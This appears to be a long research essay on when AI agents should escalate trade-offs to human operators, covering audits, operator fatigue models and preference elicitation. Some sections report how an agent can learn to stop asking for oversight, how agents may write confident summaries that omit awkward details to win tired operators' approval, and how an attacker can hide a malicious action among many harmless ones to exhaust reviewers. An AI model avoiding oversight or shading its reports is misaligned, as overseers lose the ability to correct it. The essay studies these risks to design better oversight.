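An operator can notice when the agent asks a needless question, but if the agent fails to ask a necessary one, the decision usually goes through without review. A company that judges how well the agent chooses its questions only by the requests operators receive will therefore miss the questions it should have asked.

*Shall We Approve?* (2026) gives two examples with auto mode. In one, a user asked the agent to deploy a project with a particular tool, and the tool also overwrote a source file. In the other, a requested database update also deleted three tables. Each command was exactly what the user had asked for, so checking it against the request didn't reveal the problem. The paper proposes running commands in an isolated copy first and showing the approver what changed. A trial run can reveal deleted tables, but it can't show which side of a trade-off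 the company would have preferred.

A company can audit a random sample of the trade-offs that the agent settled without escalating. If 1% of those decisions are bad, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one of them. At two minutes per case, the audit takes ten hours, or half an hour a day over 20 working days. This leaves the operator less time for live requests, but no agent is waiting for the answer, so the operator can audit without hurrying.

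The 95% figure assumes that the auditor recognises every bad decision. An auditor who recognises only half of them has a 78% chance of finding at least one, and would need about 600 cases to reach 95%. The audit should also hide the agent's choice of supplier until the auditor has picked one, since otherwise it may only measure how willing the auditor is to agree with the agent. A decision would count as bad if the auditor prefers another supplier strongly enough that the agent should have asked the operator. If the auditor finds A and B incommensurable, neither choice is bad, although the sample may still show that the agent favours A far more often than the company would like.

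An audit that finds no bad decisions among 300 is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 1%, which could mean two bad decisions a day for an agent that settles 200 trade-offs a day. Rare but expensive mistakes are easy to miss. If one decision in a thousand is bad, a sample of 300 has only a 26% chance of including one. The company can improve its odds of catching expensive mistakes by auditing a larger share of the big orders.

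The company should not let the agent choose which decisions to audit by how unsure it was. The audit is most useful for finding decisions the agent was confident about but got wrong, and that sample would leave them out. Comparing the agent's stated confidence with the auditor's choices also gives the company the calibration figures it needs for the escalation rule. If the auditor agrees with only 70% of the choices in which the agent was 90% confident, the agent has been asking too rarely.

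## How often to ask an operator who tires

Under the rule for a single question, the agent compares the regret that an answer would prevent with a fixed penalty for time and delay. If operators check less carefully as requests pile up, that penalty isn't fixed. A question about a trivial order in the morning can make the operator miss a bad recommendation in the afternoon, and the agent doesn't count that loss when deciding whether to ask either question.

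### Why extra questions can reduce the number of mistakes caught

In a toy model with invented numbers, an agent sends the operator *n* requests a day, each with one recommendation. One in ten recommendations is bad, meaning the operator would reject it on reflection. The operator catches each bad one with probability e^(−*kn*), where *k* sets how quickly a heavier workload makes checking worse. The expected number of catches a day is 0.1*n* × e^(−*kn*), which peaks at *n* = 1/*k*. If *k* is 0.02, the operator is expected to catch the most bad recommendations at 50 requests a day.

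| Requests a day | Bad recommendations among them | Chance of catching each | Expected catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.5 | 61% | 1.5 |
| 50 | 5 | 37% | 1.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 14% | 1.4 |
| 200 | 20 | 2% | 0.4 |

Each extra request gives the operator another chance to catch something but makes every other check that day slightly worse. This makes the request worth (1 − *kn*) times what it would be worth if it didn't affect the other checks. At 25 requests a day, half of that value remains, and at 50 none does. An agent that evaluates each question separately would keep asking well past that point.

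The peak depends on the assumption that all requests are equally risky. Suppose instead that the agent sends the riskiest first, and that the chance of a bad recommendation starts at 20% and halves every 35 cases. The best number of requests is then 35. The operator receives about five bad recommendations and catches half of them. Sending 50 requests would add 1.3 bad recommendations but lower the expected catches from 2.5 to 2.3, because the additional cases are less risky than the earlier ones but just as tiring.

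Nobody knows the right value of *k*. In Anthropic's study with planted commands, the share of commands stopped fell from 17% to 5%. If fatigue caused the whole drop, *k* would be about 0.024. The Swedish nurses' ratings barely changed over a shift of about 26 calls, which suggests that *k* is close to zero for slower work. In that case there is no peak, and the only limit is the operator's time.

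Which checks fatigue affects matters as much as how fast it builds. In the toy model, each added request lowers the quality of every check that day, as if the operator set a pace to suit the expected workload. Suppose instead that each request affected only the ones after it, so that the operator caught a bad recommendation in the first request with probability e^(−*k*), one in the second with probability e^(−2*k*), and so on. An extra request at the end of the day would then not affect earlier checks. If all cases were equally risky, expected catches would rise toward about five a day and never fall.

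### A simulated reviewer worn down by requests

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who handles requests from a coding agent and whose reliability depends on how many requests came before. A guard gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100, lets low-scoring actions run and sends the rest to the reviewer. Fixed rules score the clear cases, and a language model scores the others.

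Turan tested the guard on 125 actions. Most were chosen to be hard, such as a disguised deletion command or a harmless command that looks alarming. Turan labelled 42 of the 125 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block.

Three other reviewers labelled the same actions and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, which researchers usually call moderate agreement. Fleiss' kappa measures how far several raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

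kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. If two reviewers would agree on 40% of the actions by chance, a kappa of 0.52 means they agreed on about 71%.

A language model played all three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. Turan chose the roles to differ in this way, so the 0.52 may reflect that choice more than any disagreement among real reviewers. The majority verdict matched Turan's own label for 74% of the actions.

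Turan first assumed that the reviewer always answers correctly, and made the penalty for allowing an action on the block list 50 times the penalty for a needless question. Under these assumptions, the policy with the lowest penalty was to send the reviewer almost everything, because the guard could catch the dangerous actions only by escalating nearly all the safe ones too. A smaller penalty for missed dangerous actions would have favoured fewer questions.

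Turan then simulated a reviewer who tires. The reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a certain number of requests, called the capacity, and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25, reliability is 50% at the 50th request and reaches the floor at the 65th. In the table, "dangerous" actions include those that need approval as well as those that should be blocked.

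| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when escalating everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything is worse than escalating about two thirds, whatever the reviewer's capacity. Turan says this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not direct evidence about people. The labels and risk scores are real, but the reviewer is simulated with a formula, and every result comes from the same 125 actions. Real reviewers also make mistakes when fresh, so they would let more through than the table shows.

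The peak has a different cause in the simulation than in the toy model. An extra request can't spoil earlier checks, so it does harm only by pushing later, more dangerous actions further down the queue. A company could avoid much of this harm by collecting requests and showing the operator the riskiest first, but this isn't possible if the agent has to wait for each answer before it can continue.

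An attacker could exploit the same fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In another simulation, with a capacity of 25, Turan compared a guard that escalates 88% of harmless actions with one that escalates 26%. After 50 harmless actions, the malicious one got past the first guard's reviewer 40% of the time and never got past the second's. It began to get past the second reviewer after about 100 harmless actions, and by 250 the attack succeeded 80% of the time against either guard. Escalating fewer harmless actions means an attacker needs more of them to succeed, but it doesn't prevent the attack.

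### Training a model to hand over cases

Learning to defer uses training instead of a threshold set by hand. A developer trains a classifier to answer cases and a rejector to decide which cases to pass to a human expert. During training, a wrong answer counts against the system whether the classifier or the human gave it. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) gives the resulting rule, which is to pass a case on if the expert is at least as likely as the classifier to be right. A classifier that is only 60% sure should therefore keep the case if the expert would be right half the time.

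Most versions treat the expert's accuracy as constant. Turan describes one, DeCCaF, that limits how many cases each expert receives but still assumes that an expert's error rate does not change with workload.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models an expert's accuracy as depending on how many cases the expert has already handled. The simulated experts improve as they warm up, then decline along an S-shaped curve. In one example, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and falls toward 70%. The system, FALCON, counts the cases it has passed to the expert, so it can learn to decide a hard case itself late in the day, even if it would have passed on the same case earlier.

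The developer also sets a lower and an upper limit on the expert's workload. If FALCON passes on too many cases during training, the penalty for passing on another rises, and if it passes on too few, a second penalty leads it to pass on more. Zhang and colleagues report that FALCON was more accurate than earlier methods that gave the expert the same share of the work. But the simulated experts in those tests tired in the way FALCON's designers had assumed and recovered fully between sessions.

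Mou and colleagues' system adjusts how much it passes to the expert based on whether the expert's recent answers were right, rather than assuming a particular fatigue curve. They cite a workshop study of 197 radiologists in which specificity, the share of cancer-free mammograms that readers correctly cleared, was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. They also found nine people in an image-labelling project whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of a session. They selected those nine for their decline, so the finding is little evidence of how common such declines are.

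Both systems learn from cases with a known right answer, and the purchasing company has no such cases. It could substitute the operator's unhurried judgements, but a system that tracks recent mistakes would need one soon after each live decision. Collecting these judgements would take the time the system was meant to save.

### How being handed a case changes the answer

Developers often estimate the expert's accuracy from records of people working alone. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested whether people judge differently when an AI system hands them a case. Their 198 participants each looked for animals in 80 photographs taken by automatic cameras in the Serengeti. The AI had deferred on every photograph. With each photograph, participants saw no message, a note that the AI had deferred, the AI's prediction, or both.

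With no message, participants were right 58.4% of the time. The note alone raised this to 61.9%. On average, predictions lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%. When participants saw a wrong prediction without the note, they were right only 41.9% of the time, worse than guessing. Bondi and colleagues suggest the note made people concentrate because it implied that the photograph was difficult, though they didn't measure how long people looked. They also doubt that the pattern would hold for other tasks or for experts.

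A purchasing agent could apply this by stating why it is asking and leaving out its recommendation. The benefit might not last, though. In the experiment, only half of the photographs came with the note, which made them stand out, but an agent that escalates every trade-off would attach a note to every request.

An operator who gets only the difficult cases also has harder work than one who sees every case. Volunteers had been right about 96% of the time on a broader set of photographs. Deferral alone doesn't explain the gap between 96% and 58%, because the participants were different people and the researchers chose photographs so that the AI was wrong on half. Still, a company that measured its operator's accuracy on all orders would expect too much on the escalated ones. Deferral does save a lot of work, however. Bondi and colleagues estimate that people would review about 1,000 photographs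 a month instead of 109,000, which would take at most three hours instead of 302.

### Several agents sharing one manager

A question also makes other agents wait while the operator answers it. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this with an example similar to the purchasing company. Each agent handles one purchase and lacks one fact, such as the longest acceptable delivery time. It can search old records for the fact, do work that doesn't depend on it, or ask the manager, who is only sometimes available and answers one question at a time.

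Every question interrupts the manager and takes time to answer. An agent can keep searching after it has asked. If it finds the fact first, it withdraws the question and saves the manager the time it would take to answer.

Under these rules, the best agents sometimes ask more often. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the old records contain the fact, one search would settle whether they do, and the manager is available half the time. With Wang and colleagues' illustrative values, an agent with nothing else to do should search first and ask only if that fails, so the manager answers in half the cases. An agent that still has to work out delivery costs should ask at once, because it can do that work while the manager answers. If the manager is away, it searches in the meantime. The manager then answers in 75% of cases.

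The second agent asks early only because it can withdraw the question. Otherwise it would search first, and the manager would again answer half of the time. Allowing withdrawal therefore gives the manager more work but lowers the total cost from 3.60 to 3.55, because the purchase finishes sooner.

Which question the manager should answer first can also depend on which others are waiting. In one example, a search of the records has a 75% chance of finding the missing fact for an urgent purchase and a 10% chance for a less urgent one. If only these two are waiting, the manager should answer the urgent one first. But if a third purchase is also waiting, which is the least urgent and has no chance of its fact being found, the manager should answer the second purchase while the search for the urgent one runs, since a successful search leaves the manager free for the third. No score calculated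 for each purchase separately can produce both orders.

Wang and colleagues handle this by penalizing each question for the delay it causes, which they calculate for every pair of agents. Suppose two agents can do nothing until the manager answers, and each period of delay carries a penalty of 4 for one and 1 for the other. If the manager is available half the time, the less urgent agent waits two extra periods on average, so sharing the manager adds a penalty of 2.

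Across 864 simulated sets of three or four purchases, this policy came within 0.07% of the lowest possible cost on average. It cost 18% to 31% less than three simple rules, one of which was always to ask. It saved only about 1% compared with a policy that ignored delays to other agents, but that saving grew to 12% with 48 purchases. The manager answered slightly less often under this policy. In a small test where language models did the work and the manager was scripted, the policy saved 11% when the manager was rarely available and searching was expensive. The saving varied too much across the test's ten sets to give a reliable estimate of the benefit.

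All of these results assume that every answer is correct, however many the manager has already given. The manager in this model can be absent but never gets tired or careless, which is partly why asking more is a good policy there.

A fuller price for asking would include the operator's loss of accuracy on other requests. In the toy model, adding a request to a day with 25 others lowers the expected number of catches among those 25 by about 0.03. If each missed recommendation costs £100, that adds £3 to the price of asking, three times the £1 cost of two minutes of the operator's time. An agent that included this loss would search the records before asking more often than Wang and colleagues recommend.

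### What an operator loses when the agent rarely asks

None of these models includes the harm of asking the operator too rarely to keep them in practice. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). As Mitchell and colleagues summarise her argument, the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skill and knowledge of the situation decline, which leaves the operator least prepared when it matters most. An operator who compares suppliers every day knows which parts the factory is short of and how much a late delivery would hurt, but one who gets only two requests a month, probably the hardest ones, may know neither.

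Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents have the same effect. They cite research in which people who relied on AI lost skills, thought less critically and became worse at noticing abnormalities. They also cite developers who said they felt distant from code they had to review. Most of this evidence concerns writing, coding and other tasks with some standard of quality. No one knows how quickly a person would lose the ability to settle trade-offs.

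The obvious remedy is practice, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend that operators regularly do the underlying task without AI. For the purchasing operator, this would mean choosing among suppliers without a recommendation. Blind audits of the agent's past decisions would also give the operator practice and check the agent's work at the same time.

Practice also uses up attention. In the toy model, adding ten practice cases to a day with five live requests lowers the chance of catching a bad recommendation from 90% to 74%. The practice would have to improve the operator's checking by more than a fifth to make up for that. Doing the practice cases on a day without live requests, or after the day's last live request, would avoid most of this loss.

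Rotation moves people between tasks, or between versions of the same task with and without AI. It should help if operators tire of seeing similar prompts, but do much less if they are tired of making decisions. A new operator also has to learn what is in stock and which orders are already late. When operators settle trade-offs, the company's purchases might favour saving money or reliability depending on who is on duty, even though nobody has changed the company's priorities.

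Adding staff is the most dependable remedy for overload, and the most expensive. In the toy model, with 100 requests a day, one operator would be expected to catch 1.4 of ten bad recommendations, two who divide the requests equally would catch 3.7, and four would catch 6.1. If two operators each checked all 100 requests, they would catch only about 2.5, even if their mistakes were independent, because each would be as tired as one person working alone. But dividing the work leaves each operator with fewer live cases, so a company that hires more operators to reduce fatigue may need more practice sessions to keep them from losing skill.

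Mitchell and colleagues also suggest enforced breaks, and a break or retraining for anyone who misses a planted mistake. They tested none of these measures, though an unnecessary break does little harm.

### When an agent has reason to ask too little

The calculations so far assume that the agent asks whenever the company would want it to. But an agent that learns from rewards may learn that it gets more reward by staying quiet. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, study this as a game in which an agent and a human choose at the same moment. The agent acts or asks, and the human trusts or oversees. The human can correct the action only if the agent asks and the human oversees. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to model settings in which forcing an agent to stop is too expensive or impossible.

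In one of their tests, the agent and the human each lose 50 points for an unsafe action, 0.1 when the agent asks and 0.1 when the human oversees. Suppose an action is unsafe with probability *p* and the human oversees a share *h* of requests. In the current step alone, asking prevents an expected loss of 50*ph* points and incurs a loss of 0.1. If the human always oversees, the agent should ask whenever *p* is above 0.2%. If the human oversees one request in ten, the threshold rises to 2%, and if the human never oversees, the agent should never ask. An operator who rubber-stamps therefore gives the agent a reason to stop asking, even though both have the same goals.

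The human faces a similar problem, since overseeing an agent that never asks carries a penalty of 0.1 and changes nothing. If the agent always acts and the human always trusts, neither can do better by changing alone, however dangerous the actions are. Overman and Bayati prove that a safe arrangement with as little oversight as possible also exists, provided that safety is achievable at all. In their test, a simulated agent and human who each began by intervening about half the time reached a safe arrangement, but a pair that starts with an inattentive human might not.

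They also prove a more reassuring result. Under certain conditions, if the agent does better by acting than by asking, the human does no worse. The conditions include that the players' incentives move together and that the human gets no separate benefit from being asked. Bainbridge's argument gives a reason to doubt the second condition, because requests keep the operator in practice. Unless the rewards count that benefit, an agent can gain by asking less while the operator slowly becomes less able to help.

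The guarantee also weakens when the agent and the human have private rewards. A purchasing agent might earn credit for every order it completes and lose nothing when a delivery is late, so it loses more than the company does by waiting for an answer. Overman and Bayati show that if private rewards shift each player's score by at most κ per step, the human can lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ) when the agent stops asking, where γ is the weight of the next step's reward relative to the current one. With κ at 0.1 and γ at 0.99, the limit is 40 points, close to the 50-point penalty for an unsafe action. In the worst case, then, the guarantee offers little protection when small differences in incentives persist over a long task.

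Overman and Bayati also trained two language models, one as the agent and one as the human, on scenarios in which an assistant uses tools such as email and payment services. After training, the agent asked in 99.4% of risky situations and 3.9% of safe ones, and the model playing the human oversaw 99.8% of the risky ones. A language model rewarded for overseeing doesn't tire of repeated requests, so the test shows that such cooperation is possible with an attentive partner but leaves open what the agent would learn from a tired one.

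Training an agent on real approvals could make rubber-stamping worse. Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which a developer treats tired operators' approvals as a sign of success, and the agent learns to write confident summaries that leave out awkward details. Such an agent might ask as often as before, but its questions would make operators less likely to judge carefully.

A company can counter the agent's incentive to stay quiet by penalising it when an audit finds that it should have asked. If the agent gains 0.1 points each time it avoids a question and the company audits 5% of its decisions, the penalty for each failure found has to exceed 2 points, or 4 if auditors recognise only half of the failures. A much larger penalty would push the agent toward asking about everything, which would overload the operator again.

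## Settling many trade-offs with one decision

Even if the agent asks less often, the operator still settles trade-offs one at a time. The operator could settle many at once by approving a plan for next month's orders, setting the weights on saving and reliability, or making a rule such as "buy from the cheapest supplier with a reliability of at least 5". A plan covers orders the operator can already see, while weights and rules also cover orders that haven't come up yet.

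Settling many trade-offs with one decision helps with both kinds of overload. An operator might spend an hour on a rule that settles 240 orders, whereas deciding each order separately, at two minutes apiece, would take eight hours. Because the rule exists before the order arrives, the agent can apply it even when an answer is due in ten seconds. People may also look harder at one large decision than at many small ones. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single prompts, though a plan gives them more to object to.

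### Asking once for each kind of dilemma

In *Learning to identify and settle dilemmas through contextual user preferences*, Chaput, Matignon and Guillermin (2023) present an agent that asks its user about a dilemma once and reuses the answer in similar situations. They tested it in a simulated electricity network where each agent manages one building's energy, drawing on a battery, a local grid and the national grid. Each agent's four objectives are the residents' well-being, affordability, equity and environmental sustainability.

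The agent first builds a set of 45 candidate actions. Five copies of it explore the simulation, and each learns nine actions. One copy weights the four objectives equally, and each of the others puts 90% of the weight on a single objective. The agent uses these weights only to direct the search, not to choose an action for the user.

The agent then estimates how well each candidate would do on each objective, as a share of the best result imaginable. The user sets a minimum share for each objective, and can also set alternative sets of minimums, such as 60% on both ecology and well-being, or 80% on ecology and 50% on well-being. The agent acts alone if at least one candidate meets all the minimums in any one set. Otherwise, the situation counts as a dilemma.

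A thesis chapter on the same system, *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences*, explains why the agent needs these thresholds. An earlier version of the system treated a situation as a dilemma whenever the Pareto front held more than one action, which made every situation in the first experiments a dilemma. In Chaput and colleagues' published experiment, the front held an average of 16 of the 45 actions, close to the 18 expected if the scores were random and independent.

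When the agent meets a dilemma, it checks its stored answers. Each applies to a context, which is a range of values for each of the 11 things the agent observes, such as the time of day or battery charge. If the current values fall inside every range, the agent repeats the action the user chose for that context. Otherwise the user picks an action and sets the ranges within which the agent should repeat it. To shorten the user's list of options, the agent drops dominated actions and then near-duplicates, whose settings all differ by less than 3%. This left an average of four options to compare, and never more than seven.

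Over 10,000 steps, the user answered 42 questions, most of them in the first 50 steps. According to the thesis chapter, the thresholds were demanding enough to make every step a dilemma, so an agent without stored answers would have asked 10,000 times. The second answer covered about 400 steps, and the third about 800.

### How much the 42 questions prove

Most of the saving came from letting a person decide which situations were alike. The thesis chapter describes two attempts to automate this. Grouping situations by the agent's internal categories produced 1,826 groups, more than half of which occurred only once. Clustering situations by distance also produced far too many groups. People don't judge similarity by distance alone. The difference between 2:00 and 2:01 a.m. probably doesn't matter to a resident, but a fall in comfort from 50% to 49% might.

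A user can also make the number of questions as small as they like. Setting every range to its full width would leave one question in 10,000 steps. Chaput and colleagues counted the questions but didn't check whether the user would have chosen the same action in the other 9,958 steps. One of them was the only user, and they acknowledge that they still need to study non-expert users.

The thesis chapter warns that an agent that asks too often becomes a burden and then unusable. It still recommends erring toward high thresholds, because an agent with low ones will settle some dilemmas in ways the user wouldn't want. This is good advice for an attentive user, but a tired operator may click on anything to clear the screen. The agent then stores a careless answer, and each answer in the experiment settled 238 steps on average, whereas a careless click affects only one case when the operator judges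 each case separately.

Some questions also come up when nobody is available, such as at three in the morning. The chapter suggests that the agent take a default action in these cases and list them for the user to settle together later.

When several actions meet the thresholds, the agent still makes a trade-off by taking the one with the highest total score. This weights the criteria equally, which the user never chose. Suppose the purchasing company requires at least 5 on both saving and reliability. Supplier B scores 5 on saving and 7 on reliability, while supplier D scores 6 on saving and 5 on reliability. Both pass, and the agent buys from B because its total is 12 and D's is 11. A buyer who wants the largest saving once reliability reaches 5 would have chosen D. A company that sets thresholds therefore also has to decide how the agent should choose among the options that meet them.

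### Learning the weights from a few comparisons

Stored answers cover only situations like those the operator has already seen. Weights apply to any situation, and the agent can learn them without asking the operator for numbers. In *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (2023), Shao, Cohen and colleagues learn the weights by asking which of two policies the user prefers. *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2018) reports that people find comparisons easier than scoring, and that their answers are usually more stable over time.

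With two objectives, a simple version halves the range of possible weights with each question. Suppose the agent knows only that the company's weight on saving lies between 0.4 and 0.8. It asks whether the operator prefers purchases that average (8, 2) or (6, 5). These tie at a weight of 0.6, so an operator who picks the first must have a weight above 0.6. The next question offers (8, 1) and (5, 8), which tie at 0.7. Six answers narrow the range to less than 0.01, which takes 12 minutes at two minutes per answer.

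More objectives mean more weights to find. The number of questions that Shao and colleagues' algorithm needs grows quasilinearly (slightly faster than in direct proportion) with the number of objectives. For example, if it grew as *k* log *k* for *k* objectives, going from 8 objectives to 16 would multiply the questions by about 2.7. The number of questions doesn't grow with the number of orders the agent later places, which makes the method attractive for an overloaded operator.

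The method assumes that the agent knows how its actions lead to results, and that the user's priorities fit a fixed set of weights. A purchasing agent knows a new supplier's prices but can only guess how often it will deliver late. Some buyers, such as the one who prefers D, have priorities that no set of weights can express. Policies are also hard to compare, since each covers every possible situation. Shao and colleagues therefore offer a second version, in which the user compares two small sets of weighted example runs. An operator might see a handful of typical orders under each policy, with a note of how common each kind is.

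People also make mistakes. *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies* models each answer as a comparison of the user's true values plus random error. In the halving method, one wrong answer permanently rules out the true weight. If each of the six answers has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all six are right is 53%. Later questions are harder because the operator values the options almost equally, but a mistake there barely changes the result. An early mistake can change it a lot, so the agent should repeat the first questions before relying on the answers.

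### Changing the rule while the agent works

The operator's priorities may change after the agent has learned them. Harland, Vamplew and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Alignment*, propose an agent that switches between already trained policies according to the user's reactions. It starts with a default policy, or with one that suited the same user before. After acting, it looks for signs of displeasure such as a facial expression, estimates which objective the user cares about more than it had assumed, and selects another policy. It can jump to the new policy or move towards it along the Pareto front in small steps. Small steps may feel steadier to the user but make large changes slower.

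This is the "review and adjust" scenario Hayes and colleagues described, except that the agent does the reviewing and the user has no questions to answer. Harland and colleagues propose it without testing it in an experiment. They acknowledge that the agent can correct itself only after it has done something the user dislikes, and that each correction fits the previous situation. In purchasing, the delay could be expensive. If deliveries take three weeks and the agent places 200 orders each working day, it will have placed 3,000 orders before anyone can react to the first late one. An operator who never looks at the orders also shows no displeasure, which the agent could easily mistake for approval.

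An agent has less to guess when its user gives explicit instructions. In *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation*, Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) built a robot that stores its user's preferences as written rules. One AI model describes what the robot's camera sees, including the type of room, the lighting, nearby objects and whether anyone is there. A language model turns each instruction into a rule for that kind of scene, and adds, changes or deletes stored rules as new instructions arrive. A separate language model call turns the relevant rules into weights that set how much the robot prioritizes a short route, distance from objects, distance from people, and speed. The robot's navigation policy can follow any such weights, so a new preference requires no retraining.

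The researchers tested the robot in an office, a home kitchen and a supermarket. When they told it to keep away from people in the kitchen, its average distance from them rose from 1.42 to 2.01 metres. Its speed also fell from 0.24 to 0.09 metres per second and its route grew longer. These averages imply that the time for a trip rose from about 14 seconds to about 43. The instruction was about distance, but it also settled a trade-off against time. A user who saw the figures for both distance and time might have accepted a smaller distance.

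In a separate study, 24 people gave preferences for several indoor scenes and rated how well they could interpret the resulting rules. The better of two language models scored 6.35 out of 7, but the participants never saw a robot act on their rules. Turning rules into weights was less reliable. On 27 test scenes, the best model's weights were off by an average of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. An error of that size can switch the purchasing company's order from B to A, so an operator should see which orders a rule would produce before approving its wording.

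### Choosing a rule by its effects on everyone

The liver-transplant project that Wang uses as an example shows how to choose a rule by its simulated results. Bertsimas, Papalexopoulos and colleagues, in *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Liver Distribution*, compared seven schemes. After giving priority to the most urgent nearby cases, one scheme ranks the remaining candidates by

score = medical urgency − λ × distance from the donor hospital.

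If λ is zero, distance doesn't affect the ranking. If λ were 0.01 points per mile, a candidate 500 miles farther away would need to be more than five points sicker to rank above the nearer one. Few people could say how many points a mile should be worth. But Bertsimas and colleagues ran each version of each scheme 20 times on records from 2010 and 2011, so a policymaker can compare the results and choose λ by its effects.

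Some objectives can only be judged this way. A surgeon choosing between two patients can't see regional inequality, which appears only across thousands of transplants. The purchasing company has the same problem with late deliveries. Suppose supplier A is £150 cheaper per order than supplier B, but 30% of A's orders arrive late, compared with 5% of B's. The company places 200 orders a month, half of them when the factory is short of parts.

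| Rule | Monthly saving | Late orders | Late orders when parts are short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always buy from A | £30,000 | 60 | 30 |
| Always buy from B | £0 | 10 | 5 |
| Alternate between them | £15,000 | 35 | 17.5 |
| Buy from B when parts are short, otherwise from A | £15,000 | 35 | 5 |

The last rule saves as much as alternating and causes far fewer late deliveries at the worst times. An operator who approves one order at a time would struggle to notice this, because each order to A looks about as reasonable as the one before.

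Simulation is a standard way to compare such rules without disrupting real transplants, according to *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies*. *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy* describes a tool for exploring the trade-offs in an overhaul that began in 2018 and covers all US policies for allocating organs from deceased donors. However, past records may not show how people will respond to a new rule.

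US policymakers adopted acuity circles, one of the seven liver schemes. It combines bands of medical urgency with circles of increasing size around the donor hospital. A later study modelled how a policy change affects patients' chances of accepting an offered organ. The researchers concluded that the current form of acuity circles may not be the best balance between regional fairness and efficiency, and suggested making the ratio of donors to waiting patients the same across regions (Medical Xpress, 2023).

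### When a stored decision stops fitting

Preferences depend on circumstances. Chaput and colleagues give the example of people who can't stand the cold, who may put their comfort ahead of ecology in winter. Their agent lets the user limit an answer to certain conditions, but this works only if the agent observes the condition that matters. Suppose an operator limits a purchasing rule by order size and stock level, and then a large customer begins to fine the company for late deliveries. The agent will keep applying the rule because order sizes and stock levels haven't changed.

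It helps to store the reason for a choice instead of the choice itself. The thesis chapter suggests this for the energy agent, whose stored answers each name one action. An instruction to buy from supplier A becomes a bad one if A doubles its prices, while an instruction to buy from the cheapest supplier with a reliability of at least 5 still works. The chapter acknowledges that users find such formulas harder to state than a simple choice of action.

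Operators can also attach exceptions. For example, the agent could ask again when an order is larger than any the operator had in mind, or when a case is close to the edge of a stored range. The triggers that select single cases for escalation could also select these exceptions. But even a small share of exceptions can add many questions. If the energy agent had treated 5% of its 10,000 steps as exceptions, it would have asked 500 extra questions, about 12 times the original 42.

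An expiry date deals with changes that no exception anticipates. The robot built by Sethuraman and colleagues removes a rule only when its user contradicts it, so an outdated rule survives as long as nobody notices it. A company could instead make every rule lapse unless the operator renews it. The right interval depends on what a review costs and what an outdated rule costs. Suppose a review takes an hour of the operator's time, at £30, a rule has a 1 in 250 chance of going out of date on any working day, and using an outdated rule loses £24 a day. With a review every *T* days, an outdated rule stays in use for about *T*/2 days before someone catches it. The average daily cost is then about

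30/*T* + (1/250) × (*T*/2) × 24,

which is lowest when *T* is 25 working days. A rule that does four times as much damage when outdated should get a review twice as often.

Reviewing rules when they expire takes up some of the time the rules save the operator. With 42 rules on this schedule, reviews would take about an hour and 40 minutes a day. Operators can also start approving renewals by habit. The operator should therefore decide a few recent cases again without seeing how the rule settled them, and renew the rule only if the decisions match.

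### One mistake repeated in every case

If an operator judges 200 orders separately, with an independent 20% chance of error on each, about 40 judgements will be wrong, and usually between 29 and 51. If the operator instead sets one rule for all 200, with the same chance of error, there is an 80% chance of no mistakes and a 20% chance of 200. The average is still 40, but a wrong rule causes five times that many. For late deliveries, where the harm grows faster than the number of cases, one rule is more dangerous unless the operator takes more care over it. An extra hour's thought that cut the chance of error to 5% would lower the average to ten mistakes.

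Cigna's list of accepted tests shows the danger of settling many cases with one decision. Officials expected a single change to the list to lead to thousands more rejected claims a year. The patients' lawsuit also shows why a company should check whether a law or contract entitles anyone to an individual judgement before replacing those judgements with a rule.

Repeated mistakes are easier to find than scattered ones if someone looks at the total. When the operator approves a rule, the company can record the results it expects, such as 35 late orders a month, and suspend the rule if the real number goes well above that. It could also apply a new rule to only a tenth of orders for the first month, which limits the damage while the first deliveries arrive. Neither measure catches a rule that works as the operator intended but reflects priorities the company would reject. To find such a rule,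 reviewers have to check what the company gave up as well as whether the forecast was right.

### When the first answer was arbitrary

Learning from choices causes a further problem when options are incommensurable. As Wang points out, a recorded choice may be arbitrary, and a rule can turn it into a permanent policy. Suppose the company regards any weight on saving from 0.5 to 0.65 as acceptable. Using the halving method, the agent first asks the operator to choose between (8, 2) and (6, 5), which tie at a weight of 0.6. The operator finds neither better and picks the first. The agent then rules out every weight below 0.6, and since A beats B at every weight above 4/7, it will buy from A every time. If the operator had picked the second, the agent might have settled on 0.55 and bought only from B. Arbitrary picks in each case would at least have spread the orders between the two suppliers.

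The agent could let the operator answer "neither". Wang doubts that people can reliably tell incommensurable options from equal ones, but they may not need to here, because in both cases the agent should stop narrowing the range as if it had learned a preference. The agent could also repeat a question on another day with the options in reverse order, and keep the wider range if the operator's answer changes.

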